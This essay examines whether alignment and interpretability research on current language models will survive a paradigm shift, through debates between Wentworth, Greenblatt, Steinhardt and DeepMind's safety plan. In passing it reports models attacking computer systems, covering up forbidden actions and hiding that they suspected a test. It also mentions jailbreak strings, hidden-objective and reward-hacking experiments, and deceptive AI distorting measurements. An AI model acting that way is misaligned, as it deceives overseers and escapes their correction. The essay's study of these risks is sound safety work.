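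They also found that Mamba has a circuit that does the job of an induction head, except that it writes information about a token into its memory one position late. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three existing methods, including one that steers a model by adding a vector to its activations, on Mamba and another recurrent model. Most of the methods worked. These results are better than Wentworth's square-zero remark would suggest, but all of the models were trained on text, and Mamba has a residual stream like a transformer's.

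Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the boldest claim about convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which is that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text are heading for the same representation of the world. Something like this should happen if Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right. They took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched.

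Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two matches in ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether it is strong.

The later evidence is mixed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to translate between the vectors of different text models without any matched pairs of examples. This is hard to explain unless the models arrange their concepts in similar ways. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

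Even with strong convergence, an interpretability researcher would know what to look for in a new architecture but would still have to work out where to find it. Two networks can both represent a wolf as closer to a dog than to a teapot, yet store and use that fact in quite different ways.

### Why did Anthropic's team change its aims?

In December 2026, nearly five years after Wentworth's post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more weight on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,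 2025) describes that move as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems the team can solve directly.

Anthropic was still studying transformers, so no new architecture had made its methods obsolete, and this change did not fulfill Wentworth's prediction. Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

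With at least one of its newer tools, the team may be giving up the ability to carry methods over to other kinds of model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this helped to reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. But because both halves start as copies of the model under study, the method in this form could not be used on InceptionV1, an image model that cannot produce text.

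## What do researchers who study current models reply?

Most people who defend research on today's models, such as Google DeepMind's safety team and the statistician Jacob Steinhardt, made their arguments independently of Wentworth. Ryan Greenblatt argued with him directly in 2025. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are misaligned. Commenters on Wentworth's posts have also raised objections.

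### Is the paradigm broader than one architecture?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. They assume that companies will keep building the most advanced AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. They define that paradigm by three ideas: more computation and data make systems more capable, learning and search turn those resources into abilities, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same resources. The definition also includes agents, models that act by using software tools.

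On this definition, the move from convolutional networks to transformers happened within one paradigm, though Wentworth counted it as a shift. Shah and colleagues attribute the move to scale. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, and they overtook convolutional networks at image recognition only once researchers trained them on far more than the standard dataset's million images. Shah and colleagues give more remote examples of a real shift: systems that barely learn at all, and emulations of individual human minds.

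Shah and colleagues expect the paradigm to last, partly because of progress within it. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while the amount needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved roughly every eight months. They cite an estimate that a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. They also think rivals would struggle, because companies have spent heavily on hardware suited to the current paradigm, many engineers have trained in its methods, and nobody has much reason to risk switching to something else while scaling still works. They know of no alternative that comes close, though they concede that rising costs could make a cheaper one attractive.

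If AI progress stalled, much of Shah and colleagues' research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away. A new paradigm would be worse, because many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" and they would have to rethink their whole approach. They accept this risk because they find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want safeguards that a company could add to its existing training process at short notice. Wentworth's startup argument has the same structure, but he expects the paradigm to change before very powerful AI arrives. Shah and colleagues also recommend some research that may take longer to produce results, including Wentworth's field, agent foundations, which is the theoretical study of goal-directed minds.

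A paradigm this broad can last while particular safety plans go out of date. Shah and colleagues put off addressing the risk that a model's goals might drift as it forms new concepts during use, partly because models were still poor at learning new skills on the spot. They named ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, but later models did much better. That progress weakens one of the reasons for waiting, although solving puzzles does not show that a model's goals drift. It also came without any change that Shah and colleagues would recognise as a paradigm shift.

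### How much would transfer to a different kind of AI?

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, a participant in a Redwood writing programme considered the harder case, in which the first AI able to take over the world is not a language model. Such an AI might gain most of its abilities by updating a memory bank, combine a neural network with symbolic rules, or learn to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. The writer planned to work on language models and wanted to check that the effort would not be wasted. They reached a reassuring answer, assuming that people could still train the new system to do specific things and that it was not wildly superhuman.

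Tests of behaviour transfer most easily, because they need only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers could use much of their current software to check a new kind of AI for dangerous abilities, or for pretending to share its developers' goals. They could also repeat experiments that deliberately give a model a flaw. In one, a team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, the model learns to cheat on badly designed tasks, and the researchers see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. The writer expects some interpretability tools to work too, reasoning that no general-purpose system needs all its knowledge at once, so researchers can look for the few parts that are active.

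Studying a model's written chain of reasoning is the clearest exception, since another system might not write its reasoning down. The writer is more worried that other systems may not generalise from training to new situations the way language models do. A personality test that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about the new system, and a flaw that researchers plant in the new system might behave differently from one that arises naturally.

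So mostly the questions and experimental designs carry over, and researchers would have to obtain the findings again. The writer expects AI coding assistants to do much of that work. This is a decent reply to Wentworth, because losing old work matters less when redoing it takes little effort. However, researchers can't rerun an experiment on a new system until it exists, and the results might come too late to affect how companies first build it.

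The writer also describes an indirect route, in which language models may help to build and monitor whatever replaces them. Aligned models would do this more safely. For this to work, the models must do their best even on tasks that people find hard to check, and must not overstate their success. The drawback is that more helpful models would also make the new systems arrive sooner.

Steinhardt's case is about findings rather than methods. Three days before Wentworth's post, Steinhardt (2022) argued in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* that growth in scale produces unexpected new behaviour. But later in the same series he argued that experimental findings often survive such changes. His best example is adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate alterations that cause a network to make mistakes. As far as Steinhardt knew, they had affected every neural network built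 since researchers first described them in 2013, and the main partial remedy in every case was to train the network on such inputs.

That finding would have passed Wentworth's minimum test, and it has held up since. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found near-gibberish strings that made chatbots answer harmful requests, and strings found using open models often worked on commercial ones. Steinhardt also expected networks to keep extrapolating sensibly when their training data is varied and they perform well on it. He rated current networks at about 8 on a scale from 0 (random behaviour in unfamiliar situations) to 10 (exactly the intended behaviour), but he called this a prediction rather than evidence.

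Steinhardt turned to biology for a longer record. From the 1940s, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought such simple things could not reveal much about complex organisms. Their work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's work on how a gut bacterium switches its genes on and off also applied well beyond bacteria. Steinhardt accepts that the shared ancestry of all life makes such transfer easier, but he thinks it was still far from obvious in advance that these findings would carry over.

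One commenter replied that these biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they hoped to explain. The commenter compared alignment researchers to aliens who have never met humans, study a gut bacterium to learn about them, and might conclude that they reproduce by splitting in two. The comparison is fair for AI far more advanced than present systems. Steinhardt also concedes that a deceptive AI much smarter than people could deliberately distort the measurements. He thinks the main task is to avoid ever building one.

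### Will AI take over the research first?

Greenblatt told Wentworth that many fields have no single central problem that the right technique would solve. In AI, one group can improve the training data while others work on the optimiser, the architecture or the chips, and the gains roughly multiply. Even a new architecture such as Mamba can keep most of the older components. Greenblatt agreed that a paradigm shift can make a lot of work useless, but he did not think it obvious that one would happen in AI safety before AI made human researchers obsolete.

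Wentworth replied that such fields can rely on small gains because somebody has already solved their central problem. He called it "extremely obvious" that AI safety would go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Greenblatt answered that people often fail to notice when a central problem has been solved, and that many still have not noticed this in deep learning. If Greenblatt is right, researchers cannot easily tell whether their field needs a new paradigm or only more work.

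They disagreed most sharply about the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems take over alignment research. Wentworth does not think people should leave the whole problem of aligning superintelligence to early powerful AI. He fears "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI assistant might produce alignment research that suits current models but fails on the next kind, and its users would not notice unless they already understood what carries over. He therefore thinks people need durable principles before the handoff, even if AI later discovers the next paradigm.

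Greenblatt thinks people could decide whether to trust the AI without judging that research. They might examine its judgement and its reasoning in other areas, and the AI might choose a route other than alignment research. He asked whether handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also require a full solution first. Wentworth said aliens would get us killed, while with humans it would depend on the details. He thinks a safe handoff requires people to tell good work from slop and to ensure that each generation of AI builds an aligned successor, and that anyone who could do both would already have solved the hardest part.

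Greenblatt also thought that "thoughtful and laborious implementation" of current strategies, with a lot of experimentation, could bring the risk from handing off to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and he was open to arguments for a considerably lower figure. The 25% assumes that careful effort, so it is not his overall forecast for AI or his estimate of how likely a paradigm shift is. That chance of disaster would be dreadful for any other technology, but Greenblatt claimed only that people could get the risk that low without a new paradigm.

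Wentworth could not think of any current alignment technique that would work on a computer the size of Jupiter. Greenblatt agreed that such a machine would probably not use machine learning, but suggested that people might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up deep learning, and might even stick with deep learning on purpose so that their safety tools still applied. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely to happen. The suggestion deserves more attention than it got, because it implies that the next paradigm shift is partly up to AI companies. However, a company that refused a better method would need its competitors to refuse it too.

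The two had apparently disagreed along similar lines before. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a post from January 2024, recounts such a dispute but warns that the details may be wrong, and Greenblatt commented that he did not remember it. The post also reports that Wentworth guessed "maybe 3" when asked how many paradigms separated alignment from the right one. If that was even roughly right, human researchers are unlikely to reach the right paradigm before a handoff.

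Google DeepMind's plan already allows for a gradual handoff of safety research to AI. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up separate tasks first, such as running experiments and building datasets. They think it will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, so people will need efficient ways to check the results. If this happens quickly, it supports Greenblatt's argument that AI may take over the research before any paradigm shift. It also makes Wentworth's worry more pressing, because supervisors would have to judge work they did not lead.

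Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argues that automated AI research can go only as far as the current paradigm allows. He expects AI systems to get very good at improving models in the ways people do now, but to make unlimited progress only where results are easy to check. If he is right, the handoff could go smoothly for years and then fail at the paradigm shift Wentworth has in mind. Wentworth accepts that short timelines would force people to delegate some of the work to AI. But in *The Plan − 2025 Update* he expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck, so he intends to keep working on foundations until very late.

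### Can anyone check a theory that ignores current systems?

A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts, who claimed no expertise in the field, thought his kind of research was more likely to go wrong than research on real models. The commenter argued that people reason badly through long abstract arguments unless they regularly check them against reality, and that for every simplified model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar but fail to capture it. Theories like Wentworth's would look much the same whether the most advanced AI was a language model or something else. The commenter took this as a sign that they would be useless in practice, while Wentworth thinks it makes them likely to last.

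Wentworth answers that if abstractions come from the structure of the world, researchers can test a theory of them on ordinary physical systems, without an advanced AI. Physicists already know which few quantities are enough to predict how a sealed box of gas will behave, so a theory of abstraction that gave a different list would be wrong. *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) also describes building a product so that customers could show how well the theory worked, though his image editor taught him little.

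The gas is a real test of the theory, but it cannot show that any mind uses the concepts the theory identifies. The same commenter pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a precise concept of temperature or pressure, although human brains were much the same as they are now. Commenters on the 2025 update raised other doubts, and one argued that concepts like love and humour depend on how a particular mind works, so they may not come naturally to an AI. Such concepts are closer to what alignment needs than the energy of a gas is.

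Another commenter questioned Wentworth's interest in technical diagrams. Wentworth hopes to explain their common format by the structure of the world. The commenter gave the example of methanol, which freezes at about −98°C. A simulation can reproduce that figure, but no textbook has a diagram explaining why it is not −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. Textbooks may therefore contain mainly physics that suits human minds, which would make them a biased sample for testing whether abstractions are natural.

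Research on current models also has problems with feedback. A defender of Wentworth pointed out that finding activity related to deception inside a model does not show that the model is deceiving anyone, since the activity may represent someone else's deception. Researchers first need a good account of what deception is, which more experiments will not necessarily provide.

New models do not always settle theoretical arguments either. Wentworth's plan involves finding a search process inside an AI and pointing it at a better goal. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's plan, had doubted that early powerful AI would contain such a process, because search is less efficient than rules of thumb. When OpenAI's reasoning models improved by thinking for longer, a commenter called his argument ironic in hindsight. Shah stood by it, replying that thinking for longer gives better answers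 but does not mean the model contains an explicit goal that people could replace.

### Did the next paradigm arrive within five years?

Wentworth's forecast expires on 14 January 2027, about six weeks from now. The best candidate for the shift he predicted began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. This training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the reasoning behind successful attempts is made more likely. Companies then used similar methods to train agents that can work on a software task for hours.

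Wentworth was right that the paradigm would change, by the standard of his original post. He counted the move from classifying images to generating them as a paradigm change, and reasoning models and agents are at least as big a change. Reasoning models and agents arguably meet his stricter standard from late 2022 too, because agents opened up new classes of applications, though as far as outsiders can tell they still run on transformers. Shah and colleagues would disagree, because they place chatbots and reasoning models on one spectrum and count agents as part of the current paradigm. Alignment theory still has no settled paradigm to replace.

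Wentworth's practical warning was that a shift would make narrowly adapted work useless, and his forecast did less well by that measure. Reasoning models let safety researchers also study written reasoning, and agents made it more important to control which tools a model can use. Methods for studying transformers still applied, so nobody had to restart from "square zero" as Olah's team supposedly did.

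Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in May 2026 how soon the next big shift might come. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so he expected a shift as big as transformers in about nine years and one as big as deep learning in about sixteen. He gave the first a 25% chance of coming within three years, and the second the same chance of coming within five.

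A simple formula reproduces these figures. If a paradigm is t years old, the chance that its successor arrives within the next s years is s/(t + s). Transformers are about nine years old, so the chance of a successor within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. In January 2022 they were about four and a half years old, so the chance of a shift of the same size within five years was roughly 53%. Wentworth's forecast was therefore reasonable even by his stricter standard, but he stated it with more confidence than the formula supports.

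The rule also conflicts with his reasoning later that year, when he thought a shift was due because five years had passed since the last one. Under Lindy's Law, each year without a shift makes one less likely in the following year. Little data supports either approach. Alexander suspects that the next shift will come sooner than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI can increasingly help them. But like Shah and colleagues, he doubts that companies will risk a new paradigm while scaling still works.

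Alexander expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once companies adopt it. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer was invented in 2017, and he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up their systems. A paradigm invented in 2030 could use the large computing capacity that already exists by then. Alignment researchers who waited to see it would have much less time to adapt than they had after 2017.
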